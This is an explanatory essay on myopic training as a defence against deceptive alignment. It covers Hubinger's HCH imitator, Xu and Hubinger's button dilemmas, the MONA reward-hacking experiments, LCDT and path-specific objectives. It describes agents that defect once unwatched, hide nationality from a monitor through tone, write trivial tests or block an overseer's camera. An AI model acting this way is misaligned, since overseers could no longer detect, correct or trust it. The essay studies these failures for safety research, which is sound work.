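| Values | The model does not pursue any particular distant result | Hubinger hoped so |

Hubinger requires only the imitator's values to be myopic. The imitator thinks far ahead, but its only goal is to match the current answer. TekhneMakre expected far-sighted thinking to bring far-sighted values, and found this combination "barely even logically consistent" for anything not built like the person it copies. TekhneMakre argued that imitating someone requires a model to organise its own thinking strategically and reason about distant results, which already amounts to trying to do something besides imitating.

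Language models show that short-sighted training can produce planning. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models, when writing rhymed verse, internally represented candidate rhymes for the end of a line before it wrote the line's first word. Next-word training scores a model on one word at a time, but planning still helps it predict that word. A poet usually has the rhyme in mind when she starts a line, so a model that guesses the rhyme will predict her first word better. Claude models are also trained on scores for whole answers, so the finding does not prove that next-word prediction alone produced the planning.

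This result counts against the simpler hope that a model trained one word at a time could not plan a deception several sentences long, but not against Hubinger's view, since he never wanted myopic thought. It also leaves open whether the model has any goal beyond predicting the next word, because looking ahead to a rhyme helps predict the poet's words either way.

### An agent with no interest in later reward

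In reinforcement learning, developers give an agent a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. An ordinary agent learns to maximise a sum such as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current step and r₁ the reward for the next. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. If developers set γ to zero, only r₀ remains in the sum.

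In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger use an imaginary button to examine short-sighted objectives. Pressing it gives the agent 1 point in the present episode but loses it 10 in the next. Refraining represents deception because both give up reward now for more reward later. An agent that weights the next episode's reward by γ values a press at 1 − 10γ, so it will refrain if γ is above 0.1. If γ is zero, it should press every time, but Xu and Hubinger describe several ways it might not.

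The agent might reason that the agents in other episodes think as it does. If they all press, each gains 1 point and loses 10 because its predecessor pressed, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice will therefore expect to be 9 points better off in the present episode if it refrains. This kind of reasoning, known as superrationality, does not require the agent to care about the future. In actual training, the model might gain survival by hiding its real goal, because showing it may lead to a large correction. It might also gain a small chance of being deployed, which it could value highly.

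An agent may also be unsure when it is acting. Suppose a press takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, instead of from the next agent. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past step 1,000 will refrain for its own immediate benefit. Similarly, a model that cannot tell training from deployment might behave deceptively because the expected gain is larger than the loss.

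Xu and Hubinger illustrate the effect of such uncertainty with two selfish players who may cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their moves, a lone defection is worth an average of 0.5 points to each player, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

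Another of their cases has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point, while DEFERENCE takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The agent might defer because it could be a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case deferring would improve its chances. If it were sure that it already existed, it would seem to have no reason to defer. A deployed model might likewise defer to the goals of its earlier versions in case it is such a simulation.

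These arguments all depend on the agent reasoning in unusual ways, and Xu and Hubinger suggested designing agents that don't. A commenter on their essay thought current training methods already push reward-seeking agents towards defecting in such dilemmas, if developers train them in suitable environments. The commenter was more worried about agents that come to believe they are in a simulation, because training puts little or no pressure on that belief.

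A more ordinary problem is that myopia restricts only when an agent's gains count, not what counts as a gain. A myopic agent could want, in each episode, not to press the button. It could also want to do well in training, and it would then look perfectly behaved while training lasted. Any sequence of actions fulfils some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger did not expect a goal like doing well in training to arise in practice, since it seems more complicated than most goals developers would train for, and they saw no series of small improvements that would lead to it. They were more worried that a myopic agent that wants its overseer's approval has a reason to alter the overseer's brain chemistry if it can do so straight away.

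### Incentives that training hides

Zero discounting is a property of the training, and the trained agent might still act for later gain. Krueger and colleagues (2020) study how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a content recommender judged by how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by learning what its users like, as its designers intend, but also by changing who its users are or what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it.

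One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which, as with the button, an agent's choice affects its reward in a later episode. The commenter under Xu and Hubinger's essay concluded from this work that agents might collude across episodes if training selects among whole policies, not just single actions. Population-based training does this, because developers train many agents in parallel and periodically replace the lowest scorers with variants of the highest.

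The button example shows why the method of selection matters. Over 100 episodes, an agent that always presses gains 100 points and loses 990, for a total of −890. An agent that never presses scores 0. If γ is zero, each agent's own learning rule favours pressing because it compares only the rewards within an episode, but the replacement step compares totals, so it favours agents that refrain. The developers would then have selected for far-sighted behaviour even though they set the discount factor to zero. A company that trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best overall score also selects among whole policies, though much more weakly.

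An imitator has a hidden incentive of this kind if its outputs affect the person whose behaviour it must predict next. For example, it could give her a simple plan because she would be easier to imitate while carrying it out. Xu and Hubinger expect that a truly myopic imitator would never do this. However, a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce myopia by rewarding myopic behaviour, at least until researchers better understand which solutions training favours. The commenter recommends inspecting the model's internal workings instead, which Hubinger's plan also requires.

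### Goals that refer only to outputs

Hubinger's imitator would also have an action-only objective, which scores only its output. When Yudkowsky asked why this would stop an agent from acquiring more computing power, Hubinger cited a proof by Alex Turner (TurnTrout) that instrumental convergence disappears when goals are defined over histories of both actions and observations.

Suppose an agent makes eleven moves. On the first it either switches itself off or stays on, and on each of the other ten it has two options. If it stays on, its later moves can lead to 2^10, or 1,024, different sequences of observations. If it switches itself off, it will observe the same blank screen whatever it does. Suppose also that each of these 1,025 sequences gets a random score and the agent aims for the highest. It will switch itself off only if the blank screen scores highest, and since every sequence is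 equally likely to do so, the chance of this is 1 in 1,025. Nearly all such goals therefore give it a reason to stay on.

The result changes if the scores also depend on the agent's moves. In the mathematics, an agent that has switched itself off still makes its ten later moves, although they no longer affect anything. There are therefore 1,024 histories in which it switches off and 1,024 in which it stays on, and we can pair each history in one group with a history in the other. If a goal's best history is one where the agent stays on, swapping the scores within every pair gives a goal whose best history is one where it switches off. The swap also works in the other direction, so goals that favour staying on are no more common than goals that favour switching off.

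Turner's argument applies to environments without chance events, and to goals in general. An agent with a typical goal of this kind would seem to twitch at random, and no developer would want one. Matching HCH is a very specific goal, and more computing power would help achieve it. Suppose an imitator matches HCH on 90% of questions, but could match it on 99% if it first used one answer to get more computers. If its objective is to maximize matches over 100 answers, it should use the first answer this way, because its expected total would rise from 90 to about 98. If its objective counts only the present answer, it should not, because that answer would fail to match and the later improvement wouldn't count. Hubinger's imitator therefore needs myopia as well as an action-only objective.

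The imitator also needs a firm line between itself and the world, which Hubinger calls a Cartesian boundary. If it could order computers without the order counting as an output, the order would not lower its score. He calls a boundary robust if the agent's idea of what its actions and observations are stays essentially the same whatever else it learns about the world. He expected a powerful agent's model of the world to be good enough to specify such a boundary. Yudkowsky asked whether he was picturing an old chess program with a known objective rather than a modern system trained on a loss function. Hubinger replied that he was still describing only the kind of model to aim for.

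Hubinger wrote that an action-only objective "isn't quite enough" even with such a boundary. The agent might still bargain with imagined copies of itself, turn itself into a different kind of agent, or create other agents that care about the future. He did not think these problems were very hard, and he cited LCDT, a decision rule that makes an agent ignore its influence on other agents, as evidence that they can be solved.

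He was less confident that imitating HCH would make a system powerful enough. One stronger objective he proposed was to output the hypothesis h with the highest value of P(h) × P(data | h), where P(h) is the probability HCH would assign to h before seeing the data. This objective still refers to a single output, and Hubinger thought it would be safe for a myopic agent to pursue but not for a far-sighted one. dxu suspected that only toy objectives are really myopic, and said Yudkowsky would compare such proposals to a perpetual motion machine with extra gears, which make the part that violates physics harder to find but don't remove it.

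### Where the foresight comes from

An agent that cares only about its present reward won't do anything useful in the long run unless that reward already takes the future into account. Someone has to approve or disapprove of each action based on its likely consequences. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that this makes training much harder without making it clearly safer.

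In Go, judging each move is much harder than judging the result. A simple program can determine who has won, so ordinary training can reward the winner and leave the agent to learn which moves mattered. A supervisor who had to approve each move as the agent made it would need to understand the game better than the agent does.

Ngo's argument about safety uses a short formula. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. For any M, there is an ordinary reward

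R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it. A far-sighted agent pursuing R values an action at R plus γ times the value of the best next action. M satisfies this equation, so the far-sighted agent ranks actions exactly as the supervisor does. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the supervisor gives an action 8 and the best next action 6, R is 8 − 5.4 = 2.6, and the far-sighted agent values the action at 2.6 + 5.4 = 8. The same long-range planning would therefore earn high scores in both kinds of training.

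Ngo also doubted that approval would protect the supervisor from manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. The propaganda may persuade her if she predicts it in detail, but otherwise she can't tell whether the book will sell. Xu and Hubinger discuss a version of this example and accept that there is a trade-off. A supervisor who disapproves of whatever she can't predict restricts the agent to actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain.

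Defenders of approval replied that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they judge actions than when they write reward functions. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles for points instead of finishing the race. A person watching each turn would not have approved this. Hubinger argued that imitation avoids the problem entirely because nobody has to judge whether the model's answer would work. The supervisor only gives her own best answer, and training measures how far the model's answer is from hers. Ngo found this reasonable but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods.

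In the 2021 thread, Ngo raised an objection that does apply to imitation. To copy HCH, a model has to plan for the long term as HCH does. Ngo asked why it would not simply end up with HCH's long-term goals, which seemed to him much more natural to learn than the goal of imitating HCH. A model with either goal would usually give the same answers, so nobody could use the training records to tell which goal it had. But the two models might behave very differently if they learned that their developers were about to retrain them. A model that wants only to match the present answer does not care what happens next. A model that has taken on HCH's goals, or goals close to them, may want to preserve them, which is the usual motive for deceptive alignment.

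As with the copies of Bob, Hubinger agreed that imitation training alone would likely produce a substitute goal, and relied on the later steps of his plan to prevent it. Ngo found no reason in those steps why myopia should be more natural than obeying humans. Hubinger answered that people already know how to build myopic optimizers if these don't have to be competitive, whereas nobody knows how to build an optimizer that obeys humans at any level of ability. Ngo asked which optimizers he meant, and got no answer in the thread. They disagree about what training tends to produce, so neither Turner's proof nor the formula for R can settle the question.

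### Training on one step at a time

The formula does show that a discount factor of zero cannot make an agent safe if its supervisor's approval rewards the wrong plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested whether the way an overseer arrives at her approval makes a difference. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, trained agents to choose the action that maximises

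rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. Training then has no reason to favour a long-term plan unless she can see why its steps are useful.

They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score for behaviour its designers would not want, using steps that work only in combination. In one of their tasks, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A second model penalises any mention of nationality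 in the rewritten text.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, but it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low, but for an English teacher with the same figures, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on applications. The MONA agent, which received the same rewards, scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

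The slanted summary resembles the misleading report that the planner sent to the reviewer, in which no sentence is false. MONA prevented the slant even though the monitor could not recognise it, because the agent got no reward for the slant at the step where it wrote the summary. The monitor seems to have mattered very little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality only through tone, probably because the original model already tended not to mention it.

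In another task, a language model had to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed a better set of tests it had not seen. The MONA agents scored lower in training but did better on the unseen tests.

In the third task, an agent in a small grid with two blocks is supposed to push one into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Far-sighted agents learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in both blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one. Lengthening the agent's horizon made cheating more likely. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating.

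The experiments are small. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and the researchers built a particular way of cheating into every task. In the grid task, they also calculated the overseer's foresight from an agent that already behaved correctly, which gave her knowledge that Ngo thought a real supervisor would lack. The other two tasks are more encouraging on this point because the overseer's judgements were crude. In the loan task, for example, she checked only whether the summary mentioned nationality.

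In another experiment relevant to Ngo's formula, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with an actual outcome. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries again, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. An overseer with perfect foresight could cause the same problem. If she asked traders in a prediction market how well a summary would do, they might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score, and she would unknowingly approve the trick. MONA is therefore safest when the overseer approves only what she herself understands.

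This also limits what the agent can learn. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still detect and correct cheating in those systems. They presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

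MONA removes only the incentive created by multi-step reinforcement learning. A model whose other training has given it a character of its own might still carry out a long deception that nobody rewarded. This is a particular concern for language models, which begin as imitators of human writing. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for instance by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. MONA therefore does not prevent flattery within a single reply.

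Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Hubinger's imitator would deliver the whole design of a molecular machine as one output. If its developers wanted something more capable than HCH and trained the model on approval instead of imitation, a deception anywhere in the design would fall within a single step, where MONA gives no protection. They could ask for the design one part at a time, but the overseer would then have to see why each part was needed. Ngo had made this complaint about an agent building a simulated rocket, where the supervisor would have to know which nuts and bolts the rocket needed months before the agent used them.

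## A decision rule that ignores its effect on other agents

Developers could make an agent ignore whatever it would achieve by influencing other agents, rather than limit how far ahead its rewards count. The agent could still plan any distance ahead. Hubinger and another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, proposed such a rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), posted three months before dxu's comment.

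They had already accepted part of what dxu would argue. They wrote that defining deception well enough to catch every trick would require people to understand what they want in such detail that this is "almost the alignment problem itself". They also doubted that an overseer could apply a good definition to a system cleverer than herself. For example, an AI that paints could probably find a picture to plagiarise more easily than the overseer could trace its source. They therefore looked for an overapproximation of deception.

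### Cutting the links

LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent judges each action by what it would cause. We can draw the agent's model of the world as points joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one thing affects another. Some points are decisions, made by the agent or by somebody else.

Before it chooses, an LCDT agent traces every path of arrows from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and deletes the last arrow on each path. To predict the decisions it has cut off, it uses a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for its own action that stays the same whichever action it is considering. It works out how the other agent would respond to each action and averages the responses, weighted by those probabilities.

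Suppose the planner with four reports follows this rule. The reviewer would approve the project 60%, 90%, 85% or 80% of the time, depending on which report she gets. If the prior gives each report a probability of one quarter, the planner expects the average, a 78.75% chance of approval, whichever report it sends. Every report is now worth 7.875 points, so the planner has no reason to prefer either the false report or the honest one, and would send whichever takes the least work.

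The agent makes these cuts only while choosing, so it can still learn and accurately record how people respond to what it tells them. Hubinger argued that it would have no motive to replace the rule with a better one, because changing itself would affect only its own later decisions, which it treats as beyond its influence.

The rule allows long plans. An LCDT agent might start building a paperclip factory today because it expects, based on its prior, to continue tomorrow, as long as getting paperclips from the factory does not depend on another agent. One reader thought "myopia" was a misleading word for this, and Shimi suggested "agent myopia" instead.

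### A reason to fail early

Shimi and Hubinger tried the rule on small problems that reward deception. In one, which they call iterated imitation, an agent tries to match a human's choice between two actions in each of n rounds. It knows in advance what she will choose in the first n − 1 rounds. Each match earns 1 point in those rounds and V points in the last round.

In the last round, if the agent has failed to match the human in every earlier round, she copies its last action, so it is certain to match. Otherwise she chooses at random, and it matches half the time. An agent that matches honestly scores n − 1 + V/2 points on average, while one that fails every early round on purpose gets V. With four rounds and V = 10, that is 8 points against 10. Failing on purpose scores higher whenever V is more than 2(n − 1), which is 6 for four rounds.

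An ordinary causal planner will therefore fail on purpose. This is a small version of a problem with imitators, which have a hidden incentive to make their targets easier to predict.

When an LCDT agent decides what to do in the first round, it cuts the arrows from that decision to the human's last decision and to its own later ones. Suppose its prior leads it to expect 5 points from the last round whether or not it matches now. Matching is then worth 1 + 5 and failing to match is worth 0 + 5. The same reasoning applies in the other early rounds, so the agent matches honestly in all of them. It would do so even if V were 1,000 and matching meant giving up about 500 points.

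Under a weaker rule, the agent considers its influence on one further decision before the cuts begin, and it again fails on purpose.

A similar problem arises in imitating HCH. If an ordinary causal planner could edit its model of HCH, it might make the simulated people always give the same answer, which would be very easy to match. An LCDT agent expects no benefit from this edit because it assumes its actions cannot affect the simulated people's decisions.

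### When to defect

In the other main problem, an agent gains the most by behaving well until nobody is watching. The agent passes through N training nodes, where an overseer checks it, and then M deployment nodes, where nobody does. It can't tell which kind of node it is at, and it forgets the nodes it has already passed. At each node, it can either cooperate and move on or defect and end the run. Defecting earns 1 point in training and 4 in deployment. An agent that never defects gets nothing.

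The problem adapts a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about an absent-minded driver on a road with two exits that look the same to him. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), he gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for neither. He must use the same rule at both exits, so his best strategy is to take each exit he reaches with some fixed probability p.

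| Problem | Expected score | Best p | Score at best p | Score if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| One training node, one deployment node | p + 4p(1 − p) | 5/8 | 1.56 | 1 |

Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the driver's best plan at the start of the journey could conflict with what he should do on reaching an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency, although they accept that he has different things to consider at each stage. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) notes that, in their analysis, any plan that is best at the start is also best when he reaches an exit.

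With Shimi and Hubinger's payoffs, an ordinary planner facing one node of each kind should defect with probability 5/8. They give 1/3, which is the answer for the payoffs in the absent-minded driver problem. They also suggest that the probability might approach 1 when deployment nodes greatly outnumber training nodes, but with their payoffs it falls. With one training node and a hundred deployment nodes, the best probability of defecting at each node is about 5%. The planner then gets through training 95% of the time and almost certainly defects later.

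These corrections don't weaken the argument. An ordinary planner that defects with probability 5/8 still looks well behaved in training 3/8 of the time, and the case with a hundred deployment nodes is much worse.

An LCDT agent always defects. If it is in training, its action affects the outcome only through the overseer, so it assumes its action makes no difference. If it is in deployment, defecting earns 4 points. Even a 1% chance of being in deployment therefore makes defecting worth 0.04 points more than cooperating. Its developers want this result, because an agent with bad goals reveals them at the first training node. Hubinger hoped that an LCDT agent would misbehave in deployment only if it also misbehaved in training. Developers could then adjust it until it behaved well in training, and trust the result.

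This depends on what the agent believes about its situation. One commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs a thousand simulations of the LCDT agent and rewards it for cooperating. The reward could come from a program so simple that nobody would label it an agent, so the rule would not make the LCDT agent ignore its effect on the reward. If the LCDT agent thought it was probably in one of these simulations, it might cooperate in training after all.

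### What the agent can no longer do

An LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes she will do the same thing whatever it says. Training it on a person's approval fails for a similar reason. Koen Holtman, who had worked on related agent designs, pointed out that the agent becomes totally indifferent to its reward if a human in its environment supplies it. The agent may work well if its reward comes from a sensor that isn't modeled as an agent.

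The prior creates another difficulty, which Byrnes raised. If the agent's prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment, it won't carry out multi-step plans, but it also won't stop to gather information or think a problem through. If the prior is that it will keep acting much as it does now, it will plan far ahead again. Shimi did not know where the prior should come from in such cases. The prior makes no difference in the problems he and Hubinger analysed.

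Joe Collman, another commenter, argued that the agent's picture of the world can also become incoherent. Suppose the agent is considering burning a man's kite, which its prior gives a 10% probability. It must assume that its actions don't affect what he chooses to do, so even after burning the kite, it expects with 90% probability that he can still fly it. Holtman pictured the man making the motions of flying an invisible kite. Holtman added that the agent's calculation would always produce a score for burning the kite, though the score might be meaningless.

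Hubinger was willing to accept this. He asked what harm such an agent would do, and Collman suggested that it might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will keep producing the same outputs regardless. More generally, it would accept arbitrarily bad effects on other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that the rule is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and that developers would see any such behaviour in training and correct it.

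Collman also found that the rule allows something close to deception. Suppose you are about to press one of two buttons, and the agent rewires them so that each does what the other used to do. The agent has changed what happens when you press a button without influencing which one you press, and the rule doesn't cut any arrow between the agent and the wiring. Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring from an overseer. Collman agreed that it wouldn't try to, but saw no reason for it to tell anyone either.

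### Finding the agents

The rule works only if the agent's model of the world marks which parts are agents. If the model represents a woman as a very large number of interacting cells, with no part that counts as an agent, an LCDT agent would be willing to deceive her. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that the rule then loses all its guarantees. They hoped that "agent" might be a natural category, and expected language models to have it because so much human writing relies on it. They also suggested teaching the system to describe things as if they had intentions, as people do. People tend to do this too widely, but here that would be safer than failing to recognize an agent.

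However, labels that are too broad cause other problems. "LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" accepts that an LCDT agent would be poor at acting directly in the world, and recommends using it to simulate HCH and output the answer. Collman doubted that it could even simulate HCH well.

To simulate HCH efficiently, the agent has to choose how to run the simulation. Some parts of the simulation will behave like people, so the labels should mark them as agents. The agent must then assume that its adjustments can't affect what those parts do, even though that may be what the adjustments change. It might calculate along one path that an adjustment makes a certain output 99% likely, while assuming along another that the chance is still 50%, so it can't reliably tell a good adjustment from a bad one.

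Developers can't use a behavioural test to exempt a simulated person from the label while still applying the label to a real person who gives the same answer to every question. An exemption for anything built entirely from parts that aren't agents would also exempt real people.

Hubinger thought Collman had identified a real concern. He replied that the agent could still aim to simulate people, and would look for a way to compute their answers without running agents inside itself. He thought this might even be safer, but conceded there might be no efficient way to do it. The problem was still open when Hubinger cited LCDT in the exchange with dxu. Collman said there that the rule removed the incentives it was meant to remove, but that he expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

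### Marking what must not be influenced

LCDT ignores every influence on every agent, so it blocks polite requests as well as lies. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a narrower method, in which designers mark some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for them and easy to damage them deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers remove the system's incentive to change those beliefs at all, so they don't have to decide which beliefs it should encourage.

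An agent can have such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from its action to the thing in question and on to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same test to prove that MONA removes an agent's incentive to control anything after the present step. Here, the designers cut the arrows that lead from the action to the delicate part. They score an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the reward that a would bring if the delicate part Z were as it would have been under some default action ā. They can estimate this by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a natural rate of change, or by holding Z at its present value.

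In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects the 10 points. To prevent this, the designers mark his position as delicate and score each plan as if he were still on the path. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because its plans are now scored with him in the river. Its objective gives it no motive to harm him or to pull him out.

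Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in the simulated content recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They marked users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service. Preferences changed less than under ordinary training, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still changed because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations shift their tastes somewhat.

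The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. It hypothesises that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but also describes how this could fail, for example if the articles a user finds most interesting happen to radicalise him. The paper identifies no general way to prove stability.

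In principle, the method would suit the planner with four reports better than LCDT does. The planner's developers could mark the reviewer's belief about the fault as delicate and leave the planner free to ask her for a meeting or a later deadline. They would need a causal diagram that includes her beliefs and a way to observe or simulate them, which the paper acknowledges is difficult.

### Where the value judgements went

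The honest report also works by changing what the reviewer believes. If the planner's score doesn't count that change, the planner gains nothing by telling her the truth. Neither method distinguishes informing someone from misleading her, so neither needs a description of which influences people welcome. As a result, the developers lose the useful influences along with the harmful ones.

Path-specific objectives still require some value judgements, and the paper calls the choice of what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In the recommender test, the designers decided that a service may win its users' loyalty but may not try to change their tastes. Someone who worries about compulsive use might mark both loyalty and tastes as delicate. But naming the things a system should leave alone takes far less information than ranking every state they could be in. This weakens dxu's claim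 that a filter must be as complex as human values, at least where the delicate things are stable.

LCDT relies even less on values, because whether something makes decisions is mostly a question of fact. Some cases are unclear. A thermostat has generalised beliefs and desires in Thormann's sense, and if it counted as an agent, an LCDT agent would see no point in turning up the heating. Developers can settle such cases by asking which abilities they can do without. Hubinger said in the 2021 thread that LCDT makes myopia no harder to specify than agency. If so, a filter against deceptive alignment can be much simpler than dxu thought. Collman's objection suggests that the filter might also remove the ability to run a good simulation, which would support dxu's broader view that simple filters remove the planning along with the deception.

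Neither method would make an imitator of the lying salesman more honest. The imitator's score doesn't depend on what the buyer believes, so there is no dependence for either method to cut. Shimi acknowledged that an LCDT simulator would produce deceptive outputs if it simulated something deceptive. Hubinger proposed simulating HCH in response, but Shimi was less convinced that HCH would be honest.

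## Imitating something that does not deceive

Hubinger (evhub) wrote in reply to dxu that the remedy is "just to not imitate something that would be deceptive". He did not think developers needed to filter deception out of a dishonest target.

This could work even if dxu is right that the line between wanted and unwanted strategies is as complex as human values. An honest person already draws that line well enough without a written definition, and an imitator could learn her honesty the same way it learns her grammar.

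Developers would still need to find out whether she is honest. Suppose they check 3,000 occasions when a lie would have benefited her, and find that she told the truth every time. If she lied on one in a thousand such occasions, the chance of finding no lies would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so her true rate is probably lower. But they would have learned little about other kinds of occasions. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* thought the approach well worth investigating, but worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

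### What myopia adds

If the target is already honest, it is not obvious why the imitator also has to be myopic. dxu asked about this and suggested that the point might only be to save computing power. Steven Byrnes offered a different reading of Hubinger, without saying whether he agreed with it.

Training a real model involves events that have no counterpart in the target's life, such as adjusting the model's parameters. Bob, the trusted man in Edouard Harris's example, may plan five years ahead, but his plans are about his own world, where he has no parameters and nobody is about to retrain him. His imitator could also form plans about its own training, which Bob never had.

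On Byrnes's reading, a model that myopically imitates each of Bob's steps keeps Bob's long plans but makes no plans about its own training. Hubinger used "deception" in a sense closely tied to training, so he could claim to have ruled it out. Byrnes noted an exception, which is that developers might accidentally imitate a dangerous process that is clever enough to work out that it is running in a simulation and try to break out.

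Hubinger's own reason for not relying on the target alone was his view that most kinds of agent, if told to imitate something safe, would adopt instrumental goals that make them unsafe, such as getting more computers to imitate it better.

### A target that is both powerful and honest

dxu had a second question, and thought it the more important one. Hubinger seemed to assume that a process exists which is both powerful and honest, and that developers can get it fairly easily. In dxu's model of Yudkowsky, this is exactly what is hard to get. Either a way of thinking is general enough to consider instrumental strategies, including deception, or it is not. If it is, something inside it must separate the strategies people want from those they don't. Hubinger did not reply to this comment.

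dxu's rejoinder does not show that an honest, capable target is impossible. Thorstad can consider robbing a bank and decide against it, so a general planner can contain a filter of its own. What it does show is that someone has to find such a planner, and that it must be strong enough to be worth copying.

Harris first thought Yudkowsky's objection to copying Bob would be that nobody could find a Bob trustworthy enough. He considered this objection very strong, though perhaps not decisive.

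An ordinary person may also be less capable than the planner needs to be. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and four colleagues, finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. It suggests asking a model to predict people instead. Such a model might predict what someone more capable than anyone in its data would write, but not something beyond the ability of any conceivable human.

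*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that imitators will become much more capable than that, because developers train them on nearly everything people have written rather than on one person's work. Such a system could plan with broader knowledge than any individual has, use fast search programs and make copies of itself. However, much of that knowledge comes from people whom nobody has vetted, so the system learns from swindlers as well as from Bob.

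HCH is supposed to be more capable than one person without including anyone untrusted, since it consists only of a trusted person and her copies. The developers could also tell her not to run programs she does not understand. Supporters also like that we know what a perfect imitator of HCH would be copying, whereas it is hard to say how an AI trained to win approval would behave at its best. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano calls HCH the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "a pretty problematic model".

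Yudkowsky's main criticism is that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he compares the scheme to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room can order a meal in Chinese, but the man has no way to ask for a dish he likes. Yudkowsky imagines a chain of people who each work for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. Together they must invent a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. If they succeed only by operating a machine that none of them understands, their good intentions do not influence what the machine does.

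Christiano replied that systems become misaligned through particular kinds of optimisation, and that he wanted to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without it. He agreed that aligned agents can still together carry out a misaligned search, and that his method fails if it has to rely on such a search. He hoped that experiments on simple tasks would show whether people can divide up difficult thinking safely.

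This kind of search can mislead people even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a woman in HCH wants a convincing explanation of a plan. A thousand copies of her each write an honest draft, and she keeps the one that persuades the most readers. If a few drafts mistakenly make the plan look safer than it is, she may well choose one of those, because she is selecting for persuasiveness and not for truth.

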